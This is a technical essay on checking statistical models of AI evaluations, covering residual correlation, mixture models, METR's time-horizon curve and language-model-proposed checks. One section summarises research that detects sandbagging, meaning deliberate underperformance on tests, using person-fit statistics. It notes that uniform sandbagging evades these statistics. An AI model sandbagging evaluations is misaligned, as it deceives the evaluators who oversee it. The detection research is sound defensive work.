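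These failures weaken one of the study's conclusions. The researchers report that asking for a prediction moved DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 from reinforcement learning towards rules that track the opponent. There is fairly good evidence that GPT-4.1 followed such rules when asked for a prediction, but reinforcement learning doesn't describe how either system behaved without that request. The researchers attribute this poor fit to rigid patterns of choice and acknowledge that the differences in simulated fit limit what anyone can conclude about the underlying processes.

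### What a tolerance of 0.05 lets through

Twelve of the 21 comparisons passed. In at least nine of those twelve, the observed value lies outside the central 95% of simulated values, so an ordinary posterior predictive p-value would have flagged it. For example, the human players' switch rate was 45.5%, while 95% of simulated averages lay between 47% and 49%. Two percentage points may not matter to someone who wants to know whether influence play roughly describes human play, and a tolerance in the pass rule allows for differences that small.

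The same tolerance may be too loose for other purposes, such as using the fitted rules to compare players. Of the five groups whose payoffs passed, GPT-4.1 with the prediction prompt earned the most and DeepSeek with that prompt came fourth. In the simulations, DeepSeek came first and GPT-4.1 third. To compare players, an evaluator would need to use the difference between two groups' payoffs as a test quantity, with a tolerance smaller than the differences that interest her.

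A fixed tolerance is also looser, relative to the real rate, when a behaviour is rare. For GPT-4.1 with the ordinary prompt, the simulated switch rate was about twice the real one, but the check neither passed nor failed because some simulated averages were within the limit and others were outside it. For rare behaviour, the ratio of the simulated rate to the real one would be more informative.

All three quantities are group averages, which can hide differences between players. For example, the average rate of working would be the same if every player worked in a third of rounds or if a third of the players always worked and the rest never did. This matters less for the language models than for the humans, because agents in the same group behaved almost identically. Sohail and colleagues ran all the systems except GPT-5 at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from their output.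 Because the agents were so similar, 50 of them provide much less independent evidence than 50 people. The spread of switch rates across players would have been a useful fourth quantity, particularly for the humans, who varied most.

The check used only 350 of the 2,099 agents, because 49 belonged to the Gemini group without a winning learning rule and the other 1,700 played rock-paper-scissors. For that game, the researchers fitted the rules by maximum likelihood, which gives one best estimate per player and no posterior distribution to draw from. They validated the winning rules by parameter recovery, simulating data with known parameter values and testing whether the fit could recover them. Parameter recovery shows that the estimates are trustworthy if the rule is right, but it can't show that the rule is right, because the rule itself generates all the simulated data.

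In rock-paper-scissors, a rule based on several levels of reasoning about the opponent won for GPT-5 with a probability of 1.00. This is the probability that the rule is more common among the players than the other rules on the list. It does not measure how well the rule reproduces their play. In the inspection game, two of the six winning rules for language models reproduced none of the three quantities, and a similar failure in rock-paper-scissors would leave the probability at 1.00.

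### Local independence and the residual correlation Q3

Researchers have mostly checked item response models using residuals and held-out predictions. Many of these checks test the assumption of local independence between questions.

When the assumption fails, the fitted model counts the same evidence more than once. Suppose a grader marks medical answers against a list of criteria, two of which are "names the right drug" and "gives the right dose of that drug". An answer with the wrong drug fails both. The model treats the two failures as separate signs of low quality, although one mistake caused both. Its estimate of quality will therefore be too low and too confident.

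The usual measure of such dependence is Q3, the correlation between the residuals of two questions across systems. For questions i and j,

Q3ᵢⱼ = corrₛ( yₛᵢ − pₛᵢ , yₛⱼ − pₛⱼ ),

where yₛᵢ is 1 if system s answers question i correctly and 0 otherwise, and pₛᵢ is the fitted probability of success. It is essentially the sum of products used earlier to check pairs of questions, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1.

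Q3 is hard to interpret without simulation, partly because its average isn't zero even when the model is correct. Fitting the simplest item response model makes each system's residuals add up to about zero, so a positive residual on one question must be balanced by negative ones on others. With K questions, the average Q3 is therefore about −1/(K − 1). This is negligible for a benchmark of 100 questions, but for six criteria it is −0.2, so a Q3 of zero between two of them would already suggest some dependence.

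The other difficulty is that some pairs of questions have a high Q3 by chance. With 100 systems, Q3 for an unrelated pair varies with a standard deviation of about 0.1. An evaluator who flags every pair above 0.2 in a benchmark of 100 questions can expect to flag about 90 of the 4,950 pairs even if the model is exactly right.

She can get a threshold that allows for both by simulating it:

1. Simulate a complete table of answers from the fitted model, with the same systems and questions.
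2. Refit the model to the simulated table and record the largest Q3 over all pairs.
3. Repeat several hundred times, and flag a real pair only if its Q3 exceeds 95% of the recorded values.

Statisticians call the method a parametric bootstrap when every simulated table uses the single best estimate of the parameters. In a posterior predictive check, each table uses a different draw from the posterior distribution.

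Developers now train language models partly with grading criteria like those in the medical example. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, used GPT-5.5 to mark whether each answer met each criterion, then combined the marks into one quality score, which they used as the training reward. Their item response model gives each criterion a difficulty and a discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of meeting the criterion rises with quality. A neural network predicts both from the text of the prompt and the criterion. The formula for the quality score multiplies the probabilities of the separate marks, so it depends directly on local independence.

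Yazdani and colleagues tested the model by leaving out one criterion at a time, estimating the answer's quality from the remaining marks, and predicting the missing mark. They scored the predictions by the chance that a criterion an answer met had a higher predicted probability than one an answer failed, so guessing scores 50%. The model averaged 79.5% over four data sets, against 69.3% for using the average of the other marks.

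Most of that gain came from knowing which criteria are hard. The network reached 74.1% from the text alone, without seeing any marks for the answer. When the researchers compared different answers on the same criterion, the item response model and the plain average both scored 65.8%. Fixing discrimination at one for every criterion gave 79.4%, so allowing it to vary made little difference in this test.

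This held-out prediction test is poorly suited to detecting a failure of local independence. Two overlapping criteria make each other easier to predict, so dependence between them would tend to raise the score. An evaluator would have to look at the residuals of pairs of criteria, such as the drug and the dose, to find it.

### Systems that succeed on different questions

In the simplest item response model, a system with higher ability has a better chance on every question. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, relaxed this assumption for 1,348 language models and 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. They gave every system s and every question i a position on a two-dimensional map, zₛ and wᵢ, and subtracted the distance between them:

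log( pₛᵢ / (1 − pₛᵢ) ) = θₛ + βᵢ − ‖zₛ − wᵢ‖

Here θₛ is the system's overall performance and βᵢ is how easy the question is. Two systems with the same θ can now do well on different questions, because each is more likely to succeed on the questions near it.

On the fitted map, questions from the same task often separated by their correct answer. The Web of Lies task, for example, has 122 questions whose answer is "Yes" and 128 whose answer is "No". One system, BgGPT, got all the "Yes" questions right and all the "No" questions wrong, and another, Hebrew-Gemma, did the opposite, so both scored close to 50% overall. A third system, calme, got about 92% of the questions right for each answer.

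An evaluator who checked only total scores would not notice that the simplest item response model misses this, since the model can match every system's total. The difference in success rate between "Yes" and "No" questions would be a much better test quantity. If the two kinds of question are about equally hard, the differences in replicated data for a system that scores 50% centre on zero, with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. The observed differences for BgGPT and Hebrew-Gemma are 100 percentage points.

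Luo and colleagues then added a term for how well each system does on questions with a given correct answer, and refitted the model. They measured how strongly neighbouring questions on the map shared an answer, on a scale where 0 is the level expected if the answers were shuffled at random and 1 is complete agreement. For "Yes" and "No" questions, the score fell from 0.96 to 0.37, and to 0.11 when the term could differ between tasks. Much of what the map had shown as differences in skill was therefore tied to which answer was correct.

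The new term can change a model's rank by hundreds of places. A version of Phi-3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1 differed by only 14 correct answers in total, but on 2,158 questions exactly one of the two was right. When the researchers left the answer term out of the fitted scores, Phi fell from 396th to 814th place and DeepSeek rose from 344th to 97th.

This correction can remove real differences in skill along with preferences for a label, because the correction term combines the content of the answer, its label and its position in the list. A lower rank after the correction therefore isn't necessarily fairer. In a separate experiment with 17 language models, the researchers scored the same questions in two ways, by the probability a model gave to the option's label, such as "(B)", and by the probability it gave to the option's full text. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98. Correcting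 the label scores for the models' preferences for particular labels lowered the correlation to 0.88.

The distance term still improved predictions after the researchers accounted for tasks and correct answers. They hid about 10% of the responses from 100 systems and predicted them from the rest. Adding the distance term reduced the average log loss per response from 0.354 to 0.332, which means the typical probability given to the real outcome rose from about 70% to 72%. The loss fell in all ten repetitions, but these overlapped, so they are not independent confirmations.

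This comparison ranks two fitted models by held-out accuracy, and the map displays residual structure. Neither is a posterior predictive check. The researchers estimated a single best value for each parameter, so a full check would require a different fitting method. The check would be worth the effort for an evaluator who wanted to know whether two dimensions are enough, because the held-out comparison shows only that two are better than none.

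### Person-fit statistics and altered systems

Q3 concerns pairs of questions. An evaluator who suspects that something is wrong with one system can instead calculate how improbable that system's answers are as a whole, given its ability and the difficulty of the questions. Psychologists call such a number a person-fit statistic. A common version starts from the log-likelihood of the answers,

ℓ = Σᵢ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ],

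subtracts the value expected under the model and divides by the standard deviation.

A test might have five easy questions, each of which a system has a 90% chance of answering correctly, and five hard ones, each with a 10% chance. The log-likelihood of the system's answers, ℓ, then has an expected value of −3.25 and a standard deviation of 2.08. If the system gets all the easy questions right and all the hard ones wrong, its person-fit statistic is +1.05. If it gets two easy questions wrong and two hard ones right, its score is still 5 out of 10, but the statistic is −3.2.

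In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) used person-fit statistics to look for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test. They fitted item response models to 192 language models' answers to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. Since no one knows which released systems sandbag, they made their own examples by instructing language models to underperform, some only on certain categories of question, some only when a trigger appeared, and some on everything.

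The researchers set the cutoff so that it would wrongly flag 10% of ordinary systems. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, person-fit statistics then detected 90% of the runs with sandbagging in certain categories and 97% of those with a trigger. They worked less well on systems that underperformed everywhere, because uniform sandbagging lowers the estimated ability and the answers then look normal for a system of that ability. Similarly, a model with a single success rate can fit any change in the total.

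Rivera and colleagues needed earlier records of the same system to detect uniform changes. They re-estimated its ability from 40 questions, compared the result with the old estimate, and caught 84% of the uniformly sandbagging runs. They also compared the system's individual answers with its own earlier answers to questions matched to its ability. This detected 94–97% of cases, including those in which a different system had replaced the original behind the same interface. Individual answers can distinguish systems of similar ability. Among 41 pairs of systems with abilities too similar for a 40-question test to separate, the typical pair disagreed on 1,052 questions.

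The detection rates are probably optimistic for real sandbagging. Rivera and colleagues note that systems told to underperform are likely to be easier to catch than ones that developers have trained to hide their underperformance. The 10% false-alarm rate also limits the method's usefulness. If 10 of 1,000 runs were sandbagging in certain categories, an evaluator would flag about 9 of them along with 99 ordinary runs. That might be acceptable for a first filter, but a flag alone would be weak evidence against a system.

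An evaluator could use a person-fit statistic as the test quantity in a posterior predictive check by computing it for replicated answers. Rivera and colleagues instead set their cutoff from the false-alarm rate on real, unaltered systems, so their method flags systems that fit the item response model worse than others. This is arguably better for detecting alterations, because faults in the model that affect all systems don't cause extra alarms. But it can't show whether the model fits ordinary systems.

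Another result suggests that a model with one ability for all eight benchmarks would fit badly. The benchmark abilities fell into three groups, which the researchers call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Together, these explained 77% of the variation between systems. Systems that refused more harmful requests tended to do worse on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look suspicious. A model with a single safety ability would predict that they do better.

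### Checking in the HiBayES framework

Evaluators who fit Bayesian models with standard tools may never check the fitted models. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework and software package from the UK AI Security Institute for analysing evaluations with hierarchical models, in which systems, tasks and attempts each have their own level of variation. It recommends prior predictive checks, which simulate from the model before the fit to see whether the priors imply sensible results. It mentions posterior predictive checks once, in a list of ways to assess convergence, and adds that the article doesn't cover them. A summary on the Institute's *HiBayES* page lists hierarchical models, Bayesian estimation and formal model comparison as components of the framework.

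The other items on the list, such as agreement between several independent runs of the sampling software, test for convergence, which means that the software has found the posterior distribution. A model can pass all of these tests and still fit the data badly. For example, the single-rate model of 20 tasks failed its variance check even though the evaluator could write down its posterior distribution exactly.

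One of the examples from Luettgau and colleagues has the same structure as those 20 tasks. They tested four systems on GAIA, a benchmark for agents, with ten attempts per task. A plot of the results showed that most tasks had a success rate of 0 or 1. They concluded that a binomial model would fit such data poorly and proposed a beta-binomial model, in which the success rates come from a beta distribution that can have peaks at both ends. This model then scored better on WAIC, an estimate of accuracy on new data.

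The plot served much the same purpose as a predictive check, because the researchers compared the data by eye with what they knew a binomial model could produce. Simulating data from the model would have quantified the difference. The binomial model has a term for each task, but its prior puts about two-thirds of the probability on a standard deviation between tasks below 0.5 in log-odds. With an average success rate of one half and a standard deviation of 0.5, only about 1% of tasks would have either zero or ten successes in ten attempts. If the success rates followed a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 0.5, which has peaks at 0 and 1, the share would be 35%.

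The narrow prior may therefore account for part of the binomial model's disadvantage. The WAIC comparison also doesn't show whether the beta-binomial model predicts enough tasks that a system always or never solves. To check this, the evaluator would only need to simulate ten attempts per task from each set of parameter values the sampling software has already drawn, then count the tasks with zero or ten successes.

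## Tracing a failed check to a missing component

A failed check identifies a quantity that the fitted model gets wrong, but the cause may lie in the software or the records rather than the model. An evaluator can look for it in this order:

1. Confirm that the software has found the posterior distribution.
2. Look for faults in the data, such as scoring errors or a broken test environment.
3. Compute the failed quantity separately for each recorded condition, to find where the misfit is.
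4. Propose a component that would produce the misfit, add it to the model and refit.
5. Check the new model with other quantities and with held-out data.

Software and data faults come first because a component added to explain one of them would describe something the system never did.

### Failed computation and faulty records

Two programs can express the same statistical model and still give different replicated data, if the software samples accurately from only one of them. In *Calibration, Not Compilation*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) wrote a hierarchical model in an awkward but mathematically equivalent form, and the sampler's numerical steps broke down 104 times. The statistic R̂, which compares the variation between independent runs with the variation within them and should be close to 1, was 1.15. The model had no missing component, so adding one would have been a mistake.

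Convergence statistics don't catch every problem, so a more direct test is to simulate a data set from the model at known parameter values, fit the model to it with the same software, and repeat the check that failed. If the check also fails on the simulated data, the fault is probably in the software. Simulation-based calibration extends this test by repeating the simulation and fit many times with parameters drawn from the prior, and recording where each true value ranks among the posterior draws. If the software works, all ranks are equally common. Because this method never uses the real data, it is good for testing the software separately but poor at finding missing components. Xu and colleagues found that it flagged only 5% of programs with a deliberate fault, no more than it flagged among correct ones.

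Some analysts train a neural network on simulated data to estimate the posterior, usually because they can run the model but can't calculate its likelihood. Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025) write in *Simulation-Based Inference* that a failed check may then mean either that the model is wrong or that the network had too few simulations to learn from. They also warn that a network might pass the check perfectly even if its estimated posterior has collapsed onto the single best estimate, so a pass doesn't show that the posterior is accurate.

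To check the records, an evaluator can run a known correct solution through the scoring script, score a sample of attempts by hand, and read the transcripts of the runs that the model fits worst. Gelman and Meng, in *Model Checking and Model Improvement*, point out that correcting a data-coding error can bring an extreme p-value back to an ordinary value, so they regard a p-value of 0.00001 as hardly stronger evidence in practice than one of 0.001.

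### Splitting the quantity by condition

Suppose an agent attempts the same 50 tasks once a day for eight days. The fitted model gives each task its own success rate, so it reproduces each task's total number of successes. The evaluator uses the standard deviation of the daily totals as the test quantity. It is about 3 in replicated data, but the real totals are 31, 29, 30, 32, 18, 17, 30 and 29, with a standard deviation of 6. Fewer than one in 1,000 replicated data sets vary as much.

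The totals show that something went wrong on the fifth and sixth days, so the evaluator splits the tasks by whether they need a web browser. On the six good days, the agent solved about 12 of the 20 browser tasks and 18 of the 30 others. On the two bad days, it solved none of the browser tasks and 17 or 18 of the others. If the logs show that the browser crashed on those two days, she has found a data fault that she missed earlier. She should then rerun the 40 browser attempts from those days and keep the model unchanged.

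If she had instead used a shorter prompt that didn't mention the browser on those two days, the same numbers would reflect the agent's behaviour, and the missing component would be a prompt effect that applies only to browser tasks. Either split alone would have been less informative, because browser tasks succeeded 45% of the time over the eight days and the others 60%, which looks like an ordinary difference in difficulty.

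Each split adds comparisons, so the earlier corrections for many checks apply here too. Splitting the data by a condition also requires a record of that condition. Gelman, Carlin and colleagues, in *Finite mixture models*, contrast the heights of adults, which an analyst can model separately for men and women, with reaction times in which attention lapsed on some trials. Nobody can tell which trials those were, so the analyst has to use a mixture model, which estimates the probability that attention lapsed on each trial.

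### Adding a component and checking again

Gelman and Meng require a new parameter to have a clear meaning in the subject being studied, so that the larger model is at least as easy to interpret as the old one. Physicists are often less strict. Dax, Heimel and Louppe (2026), in *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning*, describe nuisance parameters, which are of no interest themselves but absorb errors in a model and so reduce bias in the other estimates. They add that nuisance parameters may not describe an error adequately, or may do so only in very large numbers. An evaluator who wants only an average success rate could use nuisance parameters to model unexplained differences between days. If she wants to know what the agent does, she needs a component she can interpret.

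In the example of 20 tasks with eight attempts each, the single-rate model predicted a variance of 2.0 in the task counts, while the real variance was 13.5. A natural repair is to let the success rate vary between tasks according to a beta distribution. The best fit has both parameters near 0.1, which puts most success rates close to 0 or 1 and raises the predicted variance to about 13.6.

The new model passes the variance check, but the evaluator learns little from this because fitting adjusted the new parameter to match the spread in the data. She would have learned more from a second failure, which would have shown that the component could not produce the pattern she added it to explain.

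She needs a quantity that the new parameters don't control, such as the number of tasks solved on exactly 4 of 8 attempts. The system had four such tasks, and it solved every other task on either all 8 attempts or none. The new model predicts only about 0.5 tasks with exactly 4 successes. Even if these four tasks all had a true success rate of one half, all four would have exactly 4 successes only about once in 180 times.

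Now suppose the system had web access in four of the eight attempts at each task. If she splits the attempts at the four tasks by access, she might find 16 successes in 16 attempts with the web and none in 16 without it. The model would then need a second component, for tasks the system can solve only with web access. She noticed this pattern in data she had used to fit the model, so she should test it on tasks left out of the fit. New attempts at the same four tasks would confirm only that those tasks need the web.

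### Different components, same pattern

The beta distribution represents differences in difficulty between tasks. Consider a rival explanation in which all tasks are equally hard, but the agent keeps notes on each one. Its first attempt at a task succeeds with probability one half. After s successes in m attempts, the next attempt succeeds with probability

(s + a) / (m + 2a)

With a = 0.1, one success raises the chance of another to 92%, and one failure lowers it to 8%. The probability of two successes in a row is therefore 0.5 × 0.917, or 0.458. If the agent has no memory and the success rates follow a beta distribution with both parameters equal to a, the probability of two successes is the average of the squared success rate:

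a(a + 1) / (2a(2a + 1)) = 0.458

The two explanations assign the same probability to every possible sequence of successes and failures, a known result for a model called Pólya's urn. No test quantity can therefore separate them, and neither can more data of the same kind. The evaluator can separate them by erasing the notes between attempts. Successes will then stop clustering by task if the notes caused the pattern, but will still cluster if the tasks differ in difficulty.

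Other components leave similar but not identical patterns. Pauler, Escobar and colleagues, in *Mixture models for eye-tracking data*, warn that a mixture model may drastically overestimate the number of groups when it fits badly for another reason. For example, the costs of agent runs might follow one skewed distribution with a long tail of expensive runs. An analyst who fits a mixture of normal distributions to them will need several groups to capture the tail, and might conclude that the agent has several distinct ways of working. The online textbook chapter *Mixture models* treats a mixture as an assumption about the underlying process, which the analyst has to check and compare with alternatives.

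### Reaction times in schizophrenia

*The Analysis of Repeated-Measures Data on Schizophrenic Reaction-Times Using Mixture-Models* (Belin and Rubin, 1995) used posterior predictive checks to discard mixture models that failed to reproduce features of the data and to suggest better ones. The data came from a simple visual tracking experiment in which people with schizophrenia had much more variable reaction times than other people. Psychological theory attributed at least part of the extra variation to lapses of attention that delay some responses but not others. Belin and Rubin fitted four mixture models based on this idea, which differed in how much the delayed responses could vary and in whether they treated all patients as alike.

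Gelman and Meng reanalysed the experiment with a Bayesian version of these models. The data were 30 reaction times from each of 17 people, six of whom had schizophrenia. In their first model, the logarithms of each person's reaction times varied around a personal average, with the same variance for everyone. Each response from a patient could also be delayed, and the probability and length of the delay were the same for all six patients.

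The first two patients looked much less variable than the other four. To check this, Gelman and Meng calculated the standard deviation of each patient's log reaction times and used the smallest, largest and average of the six as test quantities. The smallest was 0.11 and the largest 0.58. Almost none of the 1,000 replicated data sets had a smallest value that low or a largest value that high, and the model's predictions were off by factors of about two. The average, 0.30, had an unremarkable p-value of 0.72. Gelman and Meng had expected the average to pass because the model's parameters essentially determine it.

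The expanded model follows Belin and Rubin in adding two parameters. One is the probability that a patient has attention lapses at all, and the other allows delayed responses to vary more than ordinary ones. The table gives the estimates for the patients before and after this change, with delays converted from logarithms to ratios and 95% intervals in brackets.

| Quantity | First model | Expanded model |
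|---|---|---|
| Share of patients who have lapses | 100% by assumption | 56% (24–84%) |
| Share of responses delayed, in patients who have lapses | 12% (7–18%) | 64% (46–88%) |
| Typical delayed time relative to an undelayed one | 2.3 times (2.1–2.6) | 1.5 times (1.2–1.8) |
| Slowing on undelayed responses, compared with people without schizophrenia | 38% (19–62%) | 27% (7–54%) |

In the first model, every patient has rare, long lapses, whereas in the expanded model only some patients have lapses, which are frequent and shorter. The two models' intervals for the share of delayed responses don't overlap, so if the expanded model is closer to the truth, a psychologist who trusted the first model's error bars would have been confident in a wrong estimate.

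When Gelman and Meng repeated the checks, the p-values were 0.98 for the smallest standard deviation and 0.03 for the largest. They had added the parameters to improve the fit to these quantities, so the improvement was unsurprising. The remaining misfit was more informative, and they took it as a reason to develop the model further and collect more data. But data from only six patients may not support a much more detailed account of how patients differ.

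A later study of eye movements, *Modeling Schizophrenic Behavior Using General Mixture Components*, used posterior predictive p-values to decide how many components to keep. Its test quantity was the likelihood ratio between models with and without a component. The usual chi-squared distribution doesn't apply to this ratio for mixtures, so the researchers used replicated data to see how large it would be by chance. The p-values suggested that every component in their model was necessary.

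### Checks proposed by a language model

Belin and Rubin could draw on psychological theory when they chose what to add. An evaluator with a new kind of agent and dozens of recorded conditions may not know where to start. Li, Vajipey and colleagues (2024), in *CriticAL*, had a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, propose the test quantities:

1. Give the language model a description of the data set, the names of its columns and the program that defines the fitted model.
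2. Ask it to write test quantities as short Python functions, each of which takes a data set and returns one number.
3. Run every function on the real data and on replicated data, and calculate the p-values.
4. Apply a Bonferroni correction for the number of quantities, and keep those that remain significant.
5. Ask the language model to explain each remaining discrepancy in words, then give the function and the explanation to a language model that revises the program.

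The language model can suggest a useless quantity, but the significance of a discrepancy is calculated with ordinary code that anyone can read and rerun. However, the formula that Li and colleagues give counts a value from the real data as significant only if it is too large. An evaluator who copies the method should also count values that are too small.

Li and colleagues first tried it on artificial measurements of radon, a radioactive gas that enters houses from the ground. The radon level depended on the floor where it was measured and on the uranium in the soil. The data also had columns for county and soil type, which had no effect. They left floor out of the fitted model and generated 20 critiques. Five were significant at the 0.01 level, and four of those identified floor as the missing variable. The fifth was that the model failed to capture the range of radon values, with no reason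 given. Given this critique, the revising language model added variables indiscriminately. It often did the same with critiques from a language model that had seen the data and predictions but used no significance test.

In a second experiment, they paired artificial data sets with either the correct model or one that lacked an important feature, such as a normal distribution for data with many extreme values. They computed 24 proposed quantities for each pair. The method rejected correct models at a rate close to the chosen threshold. At every false-positive rate, it found more of the faulty models than checks on the mean and variance did. For the data with many extreme values, for instance, the language model proposed kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are.

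Li and colleagues then applied the method to real data sets and models written by experts. They scored the revised models by leave-one-out accuracy and kept the best one for each data set, which somewhat favours the revised models over the originals. The best revision beat the original by more than two standard errors on 82% of the data sets and lost by that margin on 6%. The method had a smaller advantage over revisions suggested by a language model that saw only the program, winning by two standard errors on 53% of the data sets and losing by the same margin on 29%.

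Many of the successful revisions came from quantities that compare the data across conditions, such as the difference in spread between radon measurements in basements and on the first floor. The language model could propose this comparison only because the table had a column for floor.

The method had other limits. The language model that proposed the quantities had access to neither the data nor the predictions, so it sometimes failed to identify when the data needed transforming. In one case, the fitted model predicted negative values for a quantity that can't be negative. Even after a correct criticism, the revising language model sometimes wrote faulty code.

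### A catalogue of faulty models

Li and colleagues tested only a few kinds of fault for which the answer was known. Xu and colleagues built a larger catalogue of 20 specifications, each with a correct program, a faulty one that runs without errors, and a way to generate data. The faults include omitted predictors, ignored differences between groups, and distributions that allow too little variation. They generated ten data sets for each specification, 200 in all.

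Their main test combines three diagnostics. Posterior predictive checks compare quantities such as the mean, standard deviation, maximum and number of zeros, and flag a program if a tail probability falls below 0.01. Sampler diagnostics flag computation that has gone wrong. Finally, the program's average log probability for held-out observations must be within 0.15 of the correct program's, so the typical probability can be at most about 14% lower.

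| Diagnostic | Faulty programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests (the program runs and returns finite numbers) | 0% | 0% |
| Sampler diagnostics | 6% | 2% |
| Posterior predictive checks | 56% | 0% |
| Held-out log probability | 59% | 0% |
| All three diagnostics | 88% | 2% |

The 88% is an upper limit because it includes a test that requires the correct program, and anyone who had that program would not need the test. Without that test, the checks, sampler diagnostics and simulation-based calibration together found 62% of the faults. Comparing held-out predictions with those of the best model from a small library of standard models raised this to 78%.

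The predictive checks missed many faults because most of the quantities they use summarise the whole data set. A regression that omits a predictor can still match the overall mean and standard deviation, since its noise term absorbs the missing effect. Xu and colleagues needed the held-out predictions to catch this fault, while CriticAL's language model caught it by splitting the data by floor. The combined test did worst, at 26%, on programs that used the wrong formula to turn predictors into a rate or probability, because their output often had the right averages.

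To test whether the diagnostics could help with repairs, Xu and colleagues gave faulty programs to 15 language models, with up to three rounds of feedback. The feedback described the misfit, for example that the spread of the data was extreme under the fitted model, without naming a remedy. For faults not visible in the code alone, the language models repaired 46% of programs with this feedback and 36% with only a warning that the model might be wrong. When the feedback reported that all unit tests had passed, the rate fell to 27%, perhaps because this suggested that nothing needed fixing. GPT-5.1's repair rate rose from 33% to 92% with the diagnostics, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 75% to 100%, but each figure comes from only 12 runs.

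Xu and colleagues also asked nine language models to write programs from scratch. Between 15% and 47% of the programs that ran were statistically wrong, depending on the language model. The seven more capable models repaired 84% of their faulty programs with the diagnostics, compared with 71% when another language model reviewed the code and a summary of the data. Their repair procedure stops when held-out accuracy is close to that of the correct program. An evaluator wouldn't know the correct program's accuracy, so her repair rate would probably be lower.

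### How much guidance does a failed check give?

Kruschke objects that the same discrepancy in a test quantity may result from many different structures, so an analyst who rejects a model still doesn't know what to build. He prefers to expand the model. The extra parameters then need priors and make the estimates less certain, which penalises adding an arbitrary component, but there is no such penalty for choosing an arbitrary test quantity.

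The catalogue shows roughly how serious this problem is. Xu and colleagues wrote a simple rule that uses the failed diagnostic to guess which of seven types of fault a model has. For instance, if the replicated data has too few zeros, the rule guesses that the model needs a separate source of zeros. Among the 176 faults they had detected, the rule's first guess was right 61% of the time, and one of its first two guesses was right 77% of the time. Most errors involved three faults that all make replicated data vary too little: ignoring overdispersion, restricting a parameter to too narrow a range, and using a prior that conflicts with the data. The rule had an easier task than an evaluator would, because every program had one fault from a known list.

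Kruschke's objection is therefore strongest against checks of broad quantities. The CriticAL critique about the range of radon values was correct but gave the revising language model nothing specific to add, whereas the critiques that compared floors almost identified the missing predictor. An evaluator who finds a misfit in browser tasks run with a short prompt still has to think of possible explanations herself, but she has far fewer to consider than one who knows only that the daily totals vary too much.

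If a modeller can't think of any candidates for the missing component, she can let the model's existing parameters vary across observations, as Liu and colleagues did. In their seismic example, they gave the model incorrect sensor locations. Comparing the posterior from the varying parameters with the ordinary posterior revealed that the model was wrong, but someone would still have had to work out that the sensor locations were the cause.

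Sometimes several components each remove the misfit. If she can't tell which is right, she can fit each one and compare the predictions that her decision depends on. For the agent that may or may not learn from notes, both explanations predict that it will solve about 61% of similar tasks at least once in eight attempts under the original set-up, so she can report that figure without choosing between them. If a customer will run the agent without notes, the prediction stays at 61% if differences in task difficulty caused the pattern, but rises to 99.6% if the notes did. She would need to run the agent without its notes before advising that customer.

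## A worked case: failures on easy tasks in METR's time-horizon model

METR, a research non-profit, measures AI systems by the length of the software tasks they can complete, where length is the time skilled people take. It gives a system about eight attempts at each task and fits a curve of success against task length. The system's 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve predicts success half the time. Because the curve has only two parameters, one missing component can noticeably change the reported horizons.

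### The formula and its two parameters

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, give the probability of success as

p = σ( β (log h − log t) ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here t is the time a person takes to do the task, usually the geometric mean over successful attempts. The parameter h is the 50% horizon, because at t = h the logarithms cancel and p is one half. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success at β = 1 and divides them by about 1.4 at β = 0.5.

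The formula resembles an item response model, with log h as the system's ability and log t as the task's difficulty. But METR takes the difficulty from human times instead of estimating it from the systems' answers, and it gives each system its own slope. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate p:

t = h (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is therefore h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β is 1 and about a tenth when β is 0.6. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons between a sixth and a quarter of the 50% horizons, which corresponds to β between about 0.8 and 1.

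The curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. METR notes in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (January 2026) that improving at very long tasks may even shorten a system's 80% horizon, because the extra successes flatten its whole curve.

### Failures on tasks that should be easy

Failures on very short tasks also flatten the curve. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), METR notes that systems occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy for them, where the logistic curve predicts almost certain success. To measure the effect, METR counted every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success for Claude Opus 4.6, then the system with the longest measured horizon. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. The ratio between the two horizons implies that the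 slope rose from about 0.6 to more than 0.9.

A better record on easy tasks can shorten the 50% horizon because maximum likelihood heavily penalises a curve for failures to which it gives almost no probability. Suppose a system solves 90 of 100 easy tasks. A curve that predicts 99.9% success gives these results a log probability of −69, while one that predicts 90% gives them −33. Lowering the predictions for easy tasks can therefore improve the fit a lot, and the only way to do that without moving h is to reduce β, which flattens the curve. The flatter curve then predicts more success on very long tasks. METR's suite has no tasks over 30 hours to test those predictions, so for a system near that limit h can rise too.

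An error in METR's software had a similar effect. Until 3 March 2026, the fitting procedure penalised large slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%.

METR fits the curve by maximum likelihood, weighting each task by the inverse square root of the number of tasks in its family. Maximum likelihood gives no posterior distribution, so the check below is an illustration on an invented system, not METR's own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* links to the analysis code and raw data, so an evaluator could run a similar check on real systems.

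### Checking an invented system

Suppose a system makes 400 independent attempts at tasks of each of five lengths: 1, 15, 60, 240 and 960 minutes. On 3% of attempts it fails for reasons unrelated to length. On the rest, its probability of success follows a logistic curve with a slope of 1 and a midpoint of 540 minutes. The data are the expected numbers of successes, rounded to whole numbers: 387, 378, 349, 269 and 140.

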